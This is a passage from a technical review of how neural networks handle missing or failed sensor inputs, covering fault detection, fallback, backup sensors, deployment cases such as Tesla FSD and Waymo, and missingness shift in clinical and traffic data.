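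The need for training data is harder to avoid. A detector that reports every 30 seconds takes six days to deliver as many readings as its unit has weights. A network that used the same weights for similar detectors could learn from all their readings at once.

The number of units never falls unless engineers set a limit. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that when a new input arrives and the network is at its limit, it should discard the unit whose short-term memory is most similar to the shared memory, because this would lose little. If that unit's input comes back, the network treats it as new. With a limit of 100 units, the score on imdb fell from 85.1 to 78.9, which still beat seven of the ten earlier methods. The limit was severe, since the average review contains about 124 of the 7,500 words.

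For a road network, the rule could remove the wrong unit. A detector whose readings broadly match those from the rest of the road appears redundant by this measure, but it is also the one that could replace a failed neighbour.

### Data in their true order

A few data sets would test the memory more fairly. The most relevant is crowdsense, which Agarwal and colleagues describe but did not use. It contains daily noise and air quality measurements from sensors in Spain's 56 largest cities between January 2020 and February 2022, and the task is to infer how severe the government's restrictions were. Sensors started and stopped reporting throughout that period, and one day's restrictions predict the next day's well.

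The researchers reasonably left the dataset out because 790 days are too few for a deep network. After cleaning, the version in Agarwal and colleagues' review has 786 records and 954 inputs, with about 80% of the values missing, so packetLSTM would have to learn about 17 million weights from 786 examples.

The review's spam collection is also in date order. Spam often comes in waves, so a memory of recent messages could help. The inputs are words, so this collection would test memory more than the handling of failing sensors. packetLSTM's published results don't include it.

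Independent replications of packetLSTM and tests of it on real sensor streams are hard to find. The bar-chart paper, which came from the same group six months later, does not include packetLSTM in its comparisons. It lists preserving temporal information as future work.

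## The case for detecting the loss and falling back

Imputation, masks, input dropout and expandable networks such as packetLSTM all let a model keep predicting after an input disappears. Supporters of detection and fallback object that a model can't recover information the remaining sensors don't carry. They argue that a reliable system has to detect the loss and determine whether it can still act. If it can't, it should slow down, hand over to a person or a simpler system, or stop.

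In *From Pixels to Cooperation*, Akin, Sethi and colleagues (2025) trained two agents that both had to reach a beacon in a simulated maze. One could see the walls but not the beacon, and the other could hear the beacon but see nothing. Together they succeeded in 91.4% of attempts. Versions trained with only vision or only sound never succeeded, however long they trained.

### Noticing the loss

A missing transmission is the easiest loss to detect. If a freeway detector reports every 30 seconds, a monitor can mark it as lost after, say, two minutes without a report. A range check catches impossible values, such as a negative vehicle count. Neither check catches detector E, because it still reports and the value it is stuck at, 10, is plausible.

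A monitor can also compare each reading with a prediction from the other sensors, using the same regression that filled A's gap from B's count. Suppose A and E both average 10 vehicles, with the same spread and correlation as A and B had. The prediction for E is then 10 plus 0.8 times the difference between A's count and 10, and the error again has a standard deviation of 1.8. If the errors follow a normal distribution, an alarm that goes off when E's reading differs from the prediction by more than 4.6 vehicles will go off on 1% of healthy readings.

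With E stuck at 10, the difference exceeds 4.6 only when A's count is at least 6 away from its average, which happens on about 5% of readings, so the other 95% look normal. Counting repeats works better by day, since a busy road rarely produces the same count ten times in a row, but an empty road at night produces long runs of genuine zeros.

Slow drift is even harder to detect. If E's readings drift down by a tenth of a vehicle per day, its typical error takes 46 days to reach the alarm limit. Averaging the differences over a few hundred readings would reveal the drift much sooner, but a predictor that keeps learning may adapt to the drift. A predictor that relies mostly on E's own recent past would also miss it, because E barely changes from one day to the next.

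Comparing sensors fails when they all deteriorate at once, as cameras do in fog. With only two sensors, a disagreement alone doesn't show which one is wrong.

### Most alarms are false

Take a detector that catches 95% of faults and raises a false alarm on 1% of healthy windows, where a window is a fixed stretch of readings. If one window in 1,000 contains a fault, 100,000 windows give these results:

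| | Faulty windows | Healthy windows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 999 | 1,094 |
| No alarm | 5 | 98,901 | 98,906 |

The chance that an alarm is real is

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.001}{0.95 \times 0.001 + 0.01 \times 0.999} = 0.087$$

so about nine alarms in ten are false. The detector isn't a bad one. Healthy windows are just so common that 1% of them outnumber all the faults. Adding sensors makes this worse: with 20 of them, each with its own detector and independent false alarms, 18% of entirely healthy windows would set off at least one.

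Engineers can require alarms in two consecutive windows before the system reacts, which delays the reaction by one window. If the errors were independent and the faults persisted, this would leave about 90 real alarms and 10 false ones. In practice it would probably remove fewer false alarms, because whatever caused the first one (low sun, or traffic from a football match) is often still there in the next window.

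How much a false alarm matters depends on how the system responds. Marking one input as missing does little harm if the network has trained with masks and input dropout, but stopping a car on a freeway can cause a crash. It therefore makes sense to give a first alarm a low-risk response and keep the drastic one for stronger evidence. People also get used to false alarms. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* lists excessive alerts and frequent overrides among the warning signs for a deployed model, and recommends checking whether missingness or output rates are drifting.

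### Carrying a belief through a gap

Not every loss calls for a fallback. A recurrent network can carry a belief, meaning an estimate of the present situation and its uncertainty, through a short gap. Akin and colleagues' model does this in two stages:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$$
$$\text{before the readings:}\quad s_t \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu(h_t),\ \sigma^2(h_t)\big)$$
$$\text{after the readings:}\quad s_t \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu(h_t, e_t),\ \sigma^2(h_t, e_t)\big)$$

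Here $s_t$ describes the present situation, $a_{t-1}$ is the agents' last action and $e_t$ summarises the new readings. Training penalises any difference between the two distributions, so the first learns to predict the second. If the readings stop, the model can continue from its prediction and correct itself when they return.

The researchers tested this by setting the listening agent's audio to zero at a random half of the steps. Success fell from 91.4% to 85.2%. In a version that concatenated the agents' readings instead of weighting them by attention, success fell from 82.1% to 30.9%.

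Akin and colleagues credit the recurrent belief for the difference, but both versions have the same recurrent core and differ only in how they combine readings, so the comparison is better evidence for attention than for memory. Random deletion also makes most gaps only a step or two long, and the result comes from a single simulated task that the researchers designed, so it deserves little weight until someone repeats it.

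In *MEMBOT*, Noronha and Liang (2025) compare a recurrent network with controllers that have no memory. They trained the network on expert demonstrations from simulated robot-arm tasks to imitate the expert's actions and reconstruct each observation from its belief. They then fine-tuned it on each task and, at random steps, replaced the entire 39-number observation with zeros. The table shows success rates in percent. The "simple" version is a plain tanh recurrent network, which the paper calls a state-space model.

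| Task | Controller | All observations | 80% kept | 50% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slide a plate | Simple recurrent | 95.0 | 45.0 | 9.0 |
| | LSTM | 51.2 | 27.3 | 4.6 |
| | No memory | 46.2 | 23.6 | 1.0 |
| Press a handle | Simple recurrent | 82.0 | 62.0 | 7.0 |
| | LSTM | 47.9 | 28.1 | 3.2 |
| | No memory | 39.3 | 20.4 | 1.0 |
| Close a drawer | Simple recurrent | 54.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 |
| | LSTM | 72.1 | 71.5 | 65.8 |
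| | No memory | 63.5 | 54.5 | 37.3 |

According to its abstract, MEMBOT keeps up to 80% of its peak performance with half the observations, but this is true only of the drawer task. On the other two tasks, the simple recurrent version kept less than a tenth of its success rate. The recurrent controllers still beat the one without memory on both tasks at every level in the table. But the robot pressed a handle successfully only 7% of the time, and at that rate it should have stopped.

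Noronha and Liang suggest that closing a drawer relies on the robot's joint readings, which remain available between visual observations. But their experiment replaced the joint readings with zeros too. A simpler explanation is that the arm mostly has to keep pushing the same way, so an old estimate of the state is still good enough. Writing zeros into the network may also have damaged its hidden state, as in the fusion experiments, so these results may understate how well a memory could perform.

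### When the belief goes stale

A belief carried through a gap in the inputs becomes less reliable because the world keeps changing in ways that past readings can't reveal. Noronha and Liang warn that such a belief may no longer represent the current state and can lead to unreliable control signals.

The system can fall back when its uncertainty grows too large. In the earlier Kalman filter example, the variance rose from 2 to 4, 6 and 8 over three missing readings. If the application can tolerate a standard deviation of 2.5 (a variance of 6.25), the system should fall back at the third missing reading. An ordinary GRU or LSTM doesn't produce a variance, so engineers have to add an output for it or compare the predictions of several networks. Akin and colleagues' model has a learned $\sigma$, but a learned uncertainty can be far too small in conditions absent from training.

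The fallback also takes time. Suppose a car travels at 25 metres per second, 40 metres behind another at the same speed, and its cameras lose sight of the road just as the car in front brakes. If both cars can brake equally hard, the one behind loses 25 metres of the gap for every second it delays, so it must start braking within 1.6 seconds to avoid a collision. A driver who needs two seconds to look up and brake will hit the other car even if the alert comes instantly. The system therefore has to warn the driver earlier, while vision is getting worse, or start slowing down by itself.

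Whether a system can still act depends on where it is working as well as on which input it lost. *Physics-guided Emulators Reveal Resilience and Fragility under Operational Latencies and Outages* (2025) tested a learned flood-forecasting model with its weather forecasts removed. Accuracy barely fell in American basins with plentiful data and little human management, but fell most in Indian basins with scarce data and heavily regulated rivers. A single fallback rule for all basins would either stop the model where it still works or keep it running where it doesn't.

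Stopping when an input is missing also has a drawback. The rainfall model in *Six-hourly Probabilistic Precipitation Forecasts Created From Hourly Probabilities* (2026) combines six hourly forecasts and returns nothing if any is missing. If each arrived 99% of the time, independently of the others, the model would withhold about 6% of its forecasts. The researchers suggest substitutes, such as the average of the remaining five hours, but have not built or tested any. They accept that the current rule is not yet a complete solution for operational use.

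### Backup sensors

A backup sensor avoids the dilemma by keeping the information available. If the sensor and its backup each fail independently with probability $d$, both fail with probability $d^2$, so a 10% risk of losing the information falls to 1%.

This calculation understates the risk when one cause can disable both sensors. Suppose each sensor still has a 10% risk, but 2 points of that come from a power cut that disables both. The chance of losing both is then about 2.7%, nearly three times the figure for independent failures. Two identical cameras facing a low sun may be hardly better than one, which is an argument for a different kind of backup, such as radar.

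Duplicating every sensor is often too expensive. Nüßlein, Zorn and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Sensor Redundancy in Sequential Decision-Making Problems*, choose which ones to duplicate by solving

$$\max_x\ \sum_i x_i \Delta_i + \sum_{i<j} x_i x_j \Delta_{ij} \quad\text{with}\quad \sum_i c_i x_i \le C$$

where $x_i$ is 1 if sensor $i$ gets a backup and 0 otherwise, $c_i$ is the cost of that backup, and $C$ is the budget. $\Delta_i$ is the expected gain from backing up sensor $i$ alone, and $\Delta_{ij}$ corrects for backing up both $i$ and $j$. To estimate these gains, the researchers run the trained controller with each sensor and each pair of sensors removed, and ignore losses of three or more.

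The correction matters when sensors can replace each other. Suppose a task fails only if two sensors are both lost, and each has an independent 20% risk of loss. The task then fails 4% of the time. A backup with the same risk for one sensor cuts this to 0.8%, and a backup for the other cuts it further to 0.16%, so the second backup reduces the failure rate by only a fifth as many percentage points as the first.

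The scores below are average returns, where a return is the total reward the controller collects. Backing up every sensor would have exceeded the budget, so the last column is an upper limit.

| Simulated task | No backups | Chosen backups | All backups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 424.0 | 493.3 | 498.7 |
| Hopping on one leg | 1,979 | 2,674 | 3,221 |
| Grasping with a robot arm | 22.27 | 29.41 | 30.41 |

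For the pole and the robot arm, the chosen backups gave about nine tenths of the benefit of duplicating everything, but for the hopper they gave just over half. In the four tasks small enough to check every combination, the method found the best one. The comparison left out simple rules, such as backing up the most useful sensor first, so it doesn't show that the optimisation is worth the trouble.

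Sensors in these tests failed for a whole episode. Nüßlein and colleagues note that a recurrent network can mitigate shorter dropouts, so it makes sense to spend the budget on backups for the sensors whose long absence does the most harm. The method also assumes that the system can detect when to switch to the backup. If the first sensor fails silently, the system may need a third sensor to determine which of the two is right.

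### Deployed systems whose inputs degraded

The best-documented case involves Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that relies entirely on cameras and needs a driver's supervision. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating it in October 2024. Tesla had started moving away from using radar alongside cameras in mid-2021. It had also added software to detect when visibility was too poor for the cameras.

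NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD either failed to detect common conditions that impaired its vision, such as glare, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. In several, it also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla concluded that a later update to the detection software might have affected three of the nine.

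In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million vehicles, the step that typically precedes a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. In a letter dated 2 July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA gave Tesla until 12 August to answer detailed questions. No recall or closure appears to have followed by early December 2026.

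In the letter, NHTSA asked for the size of the detection software's training data, the number of examples with fog, glare and dust, its alarm thresholds, and its counts of true and false alarms. The detection software is evidently a trained classifier, so it too can fail in conditions that its training data cover poorly. NHTSA also asked which changes Tesla had made to reduce false alarms and needless braking, and whether those changes had made the software miss more real losses. It also asked about a 2024 update that turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

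Needless braking is a concern, although the evidence of harm is limited. NHTSA closed a separate investigation of sudden slowdowns on the day of the letter, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

These findings show that the monitor missed losses or warned too late in particular crashes. They can't be used to calculate its error rate, because investigators started from crashes rather than from all the times when visibility was poor. NHTSA also suspects that gaps in Tesla's data led to under-reporting. The findings don't show whether a different driving network would have coped, or what part, if any, a recurrent memory played.

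A blackout in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 switched off traffic signals across the city. Waymo's *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes request confirmation first, and so many requests came in at once that this handover became a bottleneck and the delays added to the congestion. Smart Cities Dive reported that Waymo eventually told its fleet to pull over and park.

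If 1,000 cars each ask for help once every ten hours and each request takes a minute, two people can handle the load. If a blackout makes every car ask every ten minutes, it takes 100. Stopping didn't solve the problem either, because some of the robotaxis blocked others, as Stanford CIS observed. The cars' sensors were working, but the signal they were meant to read had vanished. The account also comes from the company itself, so it is better evidence about the capacity of a fallback than about the accuracy of the learned model.

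*Deployment and validation of the CLL treatment infection model* describes a model that Danish researchers connected to a hospital record system. It uses 84 variables to predict whether a patient newly diagnosed with chronic lymphocytic leukaemia will need treatment or get a serious infection within two years. When they deployed it, key variables were missing far more often than they had expected. The researchers say the predictions remained trustworthy because the model uses many variables, handles missing values and measures its confidence. The confidence measure allows a mild fallback, since a doctor can disregard a low-confidence prediction.

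The check used the records of 1,480 past patients, so it tested the predictions and not what doctors did with them. The model isn't described as recurrent. Waiting for outcomes would have been a slow way to find the missing variables, because each outcome takes up to two years. *Ensuring fair, safe, and interpretable artificial intelligence-based prediction tools* covers a model that predicts cancer patients' emergency visits over 30 days. It recommends "leading indicators" of model health that staff can check before the outcomes are known.

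## Will inputs go missing in deployment as they did in training?

An American healthcare provider had records of 121,329 adults who had taken a COVID-19 test, and only 40.5% of them were listed as vaccinated. Official data put the true share of the region's adults between 75.7% and 90.3%, according to *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022). Many people had probably been vaccinated at places like pharmacies or football stadiums, so the provider had no record of it. If the provider added a question about vaccination to its intake form, the recorded share would jump even though the patients had not changed.

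A model trained on the old records would then handle missing vaccination records in the new ones incorrectly. If 80% of these adults had been vaccinated, two thirds of those without a vaccination record under the old form were vaccinated, but almost none would be under the new form. Zhou and colleagues call this missingness shift, a change in the process that hides the inputs while the relationship between the inputs and the outcome stays the same.

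Researchers disagree about how to prepare for inputs going missing for different reasons in deployment than in training. Some favor a network that learns from which readings are missing, because it is more accurate as long as a missing reading still means what it did in training. Others would give up some of that accuracy for a model that doesn't depend on why readings are missing.

### What is at stake in a gap

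Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima (2026), in *Prediction with Missing Data*, describe the choice as one between two probabilities:

$$P(Y \mid X_{\text{obs}}) \qquad\text{and}\qquad P(Y \mid X_{\text{obs}}, M)$$

The first uses only the readings that arrived, and the second also uses the mask. They differ when, for example, patients with a brain injury can't tell the staff whether they take blood thinners, because a missing answer is then evidence of an injury.

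Their data came from 678 patients admitted to a Bordeaux trauma centre after high-speed accidents. For 121 of them, the records didn't show whether they needed extra oxygen, and 40% of those 121 had severe injuries, compared with 18% of the rest. If the hospital began to record this for everyone, the recorded group would include the riskier patients too, and its share of severe injuries would rise from 18% to 22%. A model trained on the earlier data can therefore go wrong even on complete records, because it has learned to associate having a recorded value with lower risk.

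The accuracy figures from Bordeaux are less persuasive. Separate models for each combination of missing inputs had a Brier score (the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities) of 0.165, against 0.228 for multiple imputation without the mask. But giving every patient the average risk would score 0.170, so the separate models were barely better than that and imputation was worse. Catoire and colleagues did not test what happens when missingness changes.

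An invented example shows how much the meaning of a missing input can change. A road is jammed 20% of the time. Its only detector fails in half of all jams but only 5% of the time otherwise, so when it sends no reading, the chance of a jam is 71%. Engineers then fix the fault, and the detector fails 5% of the time whatever the traffic. After the repair, the chance of a jam when a reading is missing is only 20%.

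| Squared error when the detector is silent | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Network that learned from silence (predicts 71%) | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| Network that ignores silence (predicts 20%) | 0.47 | 0.16 |

The first network's lead before the repair and its deficit afterwards are both 0.26, because each equals the squared difference between the two predictions. The more informative a gap is, the more the network therefore loses if the gap stops being informative.

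Ignoring the mask isn't always possible either. To learn $P(Y \mid X_{\text{obs}})$ for a given oxygen reading, researchers need the outcomes of everyone who would have had that reading, including patients whose oxygen nobody measured. Catoire and colleagues show that standard methods can estimate this distribution if missingness depends only on observed inputs and the outcome, but generally can't if it depends on the missing values themselves.

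### When the best predictor stays the same

Under some conditions a change in missingness does no harm in theory. Zhou and colleagues proved that if the model receives the mask, and inputs go missing at random or depending only on inputs that are always observed, the best predictor is the same before and after the change. Zhu, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction with Incomplete Data under Agnostic Mask Distribution Shift*, extend this to any missingness that depends only on the values observed in that record (MAR). The argument is short:

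$$P(Y \mid x_{\text{obs}}, m) = \frac{P(m \mid x_{\text{obs}})\, P(Y, x_{\text{obs}})}{P(m \mid x_{\text{obs}})\, P(x_{\text{obs}})} = P(Y \mid x_{\text{obs}})$$

The probability of this particular gap appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. Doubling or halving the failure rate therefore doesn't change the correct prediction from the remaining readings.

This reassurance is limited. The right-hand side doesn't contain the mask, so under these conditions the absence of a reading adds no information about the outcome beyond what the readings provide. The network can still use a mask to tell filled-in values from real ones. But the theorem doesn't cover a model like GRU-D when it uses a missing blood test as a predictor in its own right.

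If values are missing not at random (MNAR), the cancellation fails. In the jam example, the chance of silence is 50% in a jam and 5% otherwise, so no single factor can come out of the fraction. The same happens if missingness depends directly on the outcome, as when doctors order fewer scans for patients who are going to recover. Rockenschaub, Xian and colleagues (2024), in *Robust prediction under missingness shifts*, state that missingness has to be ignorable in both training and deployment. A hospital that knows its records well may be able to argue that missingness was ignorable in training, but it can only predict whether it will be in deployment.

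The formula still gives a correct answer for a combination of missing inputs that never occurred in training, but the network had no examples from which to learn that answer. If detectors A and B always failed together in training, for example, the network has to extrapolate when only A fails.

### When nobody marks the gaps

The vaccination records had no mask to show which values were missing. A blank meant either "not vaccinated" or "status unknown", and the software stored both as zero. Zhou and colleagues show that without a mask, the best predictor changes with the rate of missing values, even if the values are missing completely at random.

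One of their examples shows how badly an unadjusted model can do. There are two inputs and an outcome,

$$X_2 = aX_1 + \nu_2, \qquad Y = bX_1 + cX_2 + \nu_Y$$

where $X_1$, $\nu_2$ and $\nu_Y$ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Take $b = 3$, $c = 0.5$ and $a = -6$. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

$$Y = 3X_1 + 0.5(-6X_1 + \nu_2) + \nu_Y = 0.5\,\nu_2 + \nu_Y$$

The two effects of $X_1$ cancel, and the variance of $Y$ is $0.25 + 1 = 1.25$, which is the squared error of always guessing the mean.

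A model trained on complete data learns the weights 3 and 0.5 and has an error of 1. If $X_1$ then goes missing and the pipeline writes 0, the model predicts $0.5X_2$, which is $-3X_1 + 0.5\nu_2$. It misses by $3X_1 + \nu_Y$, so its squared error is $9 + 1 = 10$, eight times the error from guessing. The model had used $X_1$ mainly to remove the irrelevant part of $X_2$, which now remains in the prediction. A model retrained on $X_2$ alone would give it a weight of only 0.014 and have an error of 1.24. A mask wouldn't have helped the original model, because it trained only on complete data.

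Without a mask, nobody can tell from the records alone how many values are missing. If 25% of patients appear as vaccinated, the true share may be 25% with perfect records or 50% with half of them lost. But the ratio between the recorded shares in two periods can be measured, and Zhou and colleagues base their correction on it. If the recorded share fell from 80% to 40%, engineers could randomly erase half of the positive entries in the old data and retrain, without knowing the true rate. With the new intake form, fewer entries would go missing, and erasing can't restore those missing from the old data. For that case, Zhou and colleagues derived a correction for linear models only.

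The corrections work when their assumptions hold. On bank customers' records with invented outcomes and randomly hidden inputs, an unadjusted linear model had an error equal to 37.1% of the outcome's variance. The linear correction reduced this to 33.9%, almost matching the 33.8% of a model trained on the new data.

Both corrections failed on real records. The researchers trained linear models to predict deaths at one intensive-care hospital and tested them at another, then swapped the hospitals. The unadjusted model had an AUC of 0.593 one way and 0.576 the other, and both corrections lowered it each time, to as little as 0.511. As the researchers point out, the two hospitals probably differed in their patients as well as their record-keeping, so this was a hard test for corrections that address only record-keeping.

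### How trained networks compare with the theory

The theorems describe a perfect predictor, which doesn't exist in practice. Rockenschaub and colleagues tested trained predictors on 100,000 simulated records with 50 inputs. They hid half of the values in training and a quarter or none in testing, then compared each model to one trained with the same fraction hidden as in testing.

When missingness was ignorable, the best possible predictor didn't change, as the theorem requires. Under MNAR its error rose only slightly, and hardly at all when the inputs were strongly correlated, presumably because the remaining inputs then largely reveal the missing value. The trained models' error rose more. One that received the mask and single imputed values was generally slightly less robust than multiple imputation, and did particularly badly under MNAR with weakly correlated inputs. The researchers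 conclude that ignoring missingness helped most when missingness had been highly informative, which fits the jam example.

A network can receive unfamiliar records even when fewer inputs go missing in deployment than in training. If each of 50 inputs has a half chance of going missing independently in training, only about 50 records in 100,000 have 13 or fewer gaps, and a complete record essentially never occurs. If the rate then falls to about a quarter, 13 gaps is typical. NeuMiss, an earlier network for incomplete data, transforms the observed readings as well as handling the gaps, so a complete record reaches its final layer in a form that almost never occurred in training. Rockenschaub and colleagues changed NeuMiss to leave observed readings alone and estimate only the missing ones. Their version stayed closest to the best predictor when missingness fell, but it was less robust when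 missingness rose.

With multiple imputation, training with a quarter of inputs missing and deploying with half missing gave better results than training with half missing. The imputer had learned the relationships between inputs better from the more complete training data. An agency that expects more failures therefore may not have to throw away good data to prepare for them.

Zhu and colleagues designed StableMiss for unforeseeable changes in which inputs go missing. One network receives the mask and produces the weights that a second network applies to the readings, so StableMiss doesn't need a separate model for every combination of missing inputs. If two detectors always agree, for example, the first network can learn to shift all the weight to one when the other fails.

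The rule may still depend on coincidences in the training data. If the second detector usually failed at night, the network can't easily separate the effect of the failure from the effect of light traffic. StableMiss therefore gives more weight to the rarer examples, here the daytime failures, until failures and traffic levels look unrelated. This doesn't work if the detector never failed by day, because the training data then contains no daytime failures to weight.

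The table shows root mean squared errors on simulated data after training with 50% of inputs missing. Whether an input was missing depended on observed inputs, so the theorem applies.

| Missing in testing | Best possible | StableMiss | NeuMiss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 905 | 1,336 | 1,619 |
| 30% | 1,109 | 1,418 | 1,632 |
| 50% | 1,324 | 1,607 | 1,617 |
| 70% | 1,519 | 1,924 | 2,120 |
| 90% | 1,706 | 2,174 | 2,386 |

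When inputs went missing at the same rate as in training, NeuMiss and StableMiss had almost the same error, so an ordinary test would have shown little difference between them. When only 10% were missing, the best possible error fell by a third, but NeuMiss did not improve despite the extra readings. StableMiss did improve, but its error was still nearly 50% higher than the best possible.

The missing rate also changed in a real dataset. Hourly speeds from 1,343 roads in Chengdu were 37% missing in the first half of 2018 and 23% missing in the second, possibly because the city had added more and better sensors. Models were trained on the first half and tested on the second. StableMiss had an error of 11.84 km/h, compared with 13.97 for the next best method and 15.10 for NeuMiss. Its error on the training data was 8.39 km/h, but part of that gap would appear with any model on new data, and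 traffic itself may have changed between winter and summer. The comparison did not include GRU-D.

Another approach is to simulate the change during training. *MIRRAMS* (2025) does this for tables of separate records, training a model to keep information that predicts the outcome and discard information that depends on the pattern of gaps. It makes no assumption about why values are missing. But the model performs worse if the simulated gaps differ too much from the real ones, so engineers still have to guess roughly how inputs will go missing in deployment.

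### Starting from what will happen in use

Some shifts arise because the people who build a model fill gaps differently from the people who run it. Tsvetanova, Sperrin and colleagues (2025) studied this for clinical prediction models in *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods*. They simulated 600 scenarios with two inputs, one of which was missing for 10%, 20% or 50% of patients, for reasons that could differ between development and validation. In each scenario, they built logistic regressions using several methods of handling the gaps, validated them using several methods, and compared the results with those under five policies for handling gaps in deployment.

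If the model will run only on complete records, they advise developing and validating it on complete data, or with multiple imputation that includes the outcome. If it will run on incomplete records, development, validation and deployment should all handle missing values the same way. Multiple imputation with the outcome is then a poor choice, because a new patient's outcome is not yet known.

Models are often validated with multiple imputation and then used with averages in place of missing values, a combination that gave biased estimates of performance. QRISK, which British doctors use to estimate the risk of heart disease, has a similar mismatch because its developers designed it for complete records, but in use it fills gaps with averages. Tsvetanova and colleagues recommend first deciding how missing values will be handled in use, then planning the earlier stages to match.

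Using the same imputation method at validation as in deployment is sensible advice, but part of the evidence for it is true by definition. The study measured validation bias as the difference from a run that used the deployment method, so using the same method always gave zero bias. It deployed none of the models and used the validation data in place of future patients. On the real records of 6,600 lung-surgery patients, regression imputation and multiple imputation gave such similar results that either could usually replace the other at validation. Using the same method also doesn't help if the reasons data are missing change. When missingness depended on both the missing value and the outcome, every imputation method produced a worse model for use on complete records.

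BRITS fills in missing values using observations from both before and after each gap. A live system doesn't yet have the later observations, so a recurrent network trained on these fills would receive less accurate ones from its first day in use, even if the sensors kept failing exactly as they did in training.

### What hospitals can show

Changes in measurement habits should matter most in hospitals, because staff decide what to measure. Pike's finding that observation patterns helped within one institution but brought no clear benefit elsewhere suggests this. The results of You, Ou and Shi in *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* do too. They studied prediction sets, which are lists of possible answers meant to include the true one in a chosen share of cases. Across hospitals with different patterns of missing data, the sets included the true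 answer for 90% of all patients but only 82% of a group with few missing values, so having more data about a patient did not make the stated confidence more reliable.

Both compare hospitals, which differ in many ways besides what they measure. Following one hospital over time removes some of those differences. *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (2019) is much closer to the question, because it tested an LSTM and GRU-D on records that change over time. But it studied how to represent the inputs and did not compare ways of filling gaps, so its results can't separate a change in what staff measured from everything else that changed.

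A direct test would run the same frozen models before and after a recorded change in practice. Suppose a hospital decides that from 1 March every patient will get a blood test that doctors used to order only when they were worried. Researchers could take two networks trained on earlier records, one with the mask and one without, and run both for several months on either side of that date. A second hospital that kept its old practice would show how much accuracy drifted for other reasons. If the network with the mask stopped being more accurate only in the first hospital, and only after 1 March, the change in testing would be the likely cause.

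For a few weeks, doctors could also record which tests they would have ordered anyway. Hiding the results of the other tests would recreate the old gaps, and if the network had relied on those gaps, its lead should return.

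## Does combining more inputs make a model more fragile?

Even if inputs go missing for the same reasons in deployment as in training, a network still has to work without them. Researchers disagree about whether extra inputs make that easier. Some argue that they do, because if detectors A and B usually agree, the network can use B when A is out. Others argue that a model that mixes its inputs makes every forecast depend on every sensor. In the earlier example of 20 detectors that each work 95% of the time, at least one is usually out, so a model that mixes all 20 usually has to forecast from incomplete inputs.

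In cancer records, extra inputs can partly compensate for missing ones. *Design Choices for Multimodal Transformer Learning with Missing and Longitudinal Healthcare Data* (2026) compared transformers that used only clinical information about lung and kidney cancer with ones that also used scans and measurements of gene activity. When the clinical information was intact, the extra data brought small and inconsistent gains. When the researchers deleted the variables that describe the cancer's stage, the models with the extra data kept more of their ability to rank patients correctly.

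### Half a road network goes dark

The most direct test of the opposite view is in *Latent Channel Completion for Forecasting in Sensor Networks with Failed Detectors*. The researchers used traffic counts from three Californian road networks, PEMS03, PEMS04 and PEMS08, which have 358, 307 and 170 detectors. They compared two existing forecasters, neither of them recurrent. PatchTST forecasts each detector from its own history alone. SOFTS turns the last 96 readings of detector $c$, written $x_c$, into a list of 512 numbers, $h_c$, known as an embedding. It then pools the embeddings of all $C$ detectors into one shared summary, $s$:

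$$h_c = \phi(x_c), \qquad s = \pi(h_1, \dots, h_C)$$

SOFTS attaches $s$ to every detector's embedding before it makes the forecasts. The researchers measure what this mixing is worth by comparing mean squared errors:

$$A = 100 \times \frac{E_{\text{PatchTST}} - E_{\text{mixing}}}{E_{\text{PatchTST}}}$$

A positive $A$ means that mixing helps. To measure how $A$ changes when detectors fail, the experiment kept a random half of each network's detectors working throughout and scored only the forecasts for that half. It replaced the readings of some or all of the other detectors with each one's training average. PatchTST's scored forecasts can't change in this test, so any change in $A$ comes from the mixing.

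Suppose $s$ were a plain average of the speeds from ten detectors on a jammed road, where traffic moves at 20 miles per hour instead of the usual 60. If five detectors stopped reporting and the pipeline filled in 60 for each, the average would rise from 20 to 40, and the forecasts for the five working detectors would use it.

When every detector in PEMS03 was working, SOFTS, which mixes inputs from different detectors, did 42.9% better than PatchTST, which handles each detector separately. With 40% of the detectors out, roughly the share out across California's network on a typical day in 2005, the advantage fell to 8.6%. With half of them out, SOFTS did 7.4% worse than PatchTST, even though the detectors being scored all gave correct readings.

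Latent Channel Completion (LCC), the proposed repair, adds a step before the pooling. The monitoring system reports which detectors are offline, and a second mixing block predicts their embeddings from those of the working detectors. LCC does not estimate the 96 missing readings, because the pooling step doesn't use them.

To train this block, the researchers hid each detector with a probability of 30% and penalised the difference between the predicted embedding $\hat{h}_c$ and the real one:

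$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{comp}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}|} \sum_{c \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert \hat{h}_c - \text{sg}[h_c] \rVert^2$$

$\mathcal{M}$ is the set of hidden detectors. The "stop-gradient", sg, lets training move the prediction towards the real embedding but not the reverse. Without it, the network could make all embeddings alike, which would be easy to predict and useless for forecasting. The full loss is

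$$\mathcal{L} = \ell(\psi(H), Y) + \ell(\psi(H^{*}), Y) + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{comp}}$$

where $H$ holds the real embeddings, $H^{*}$ has predicted ones in the hidden places, $\psi$ is the rest of the network, $Y$ is the true future and $\ell$ is the squared error. The first term is there because a network that trained only on $H^{*}$ would be less accurate when nothing has failed.

The table shows the percentage advantage over PatchTST. The regression figures are based on the researchers' reported error reductions, which don't include a figure for PEMS08.

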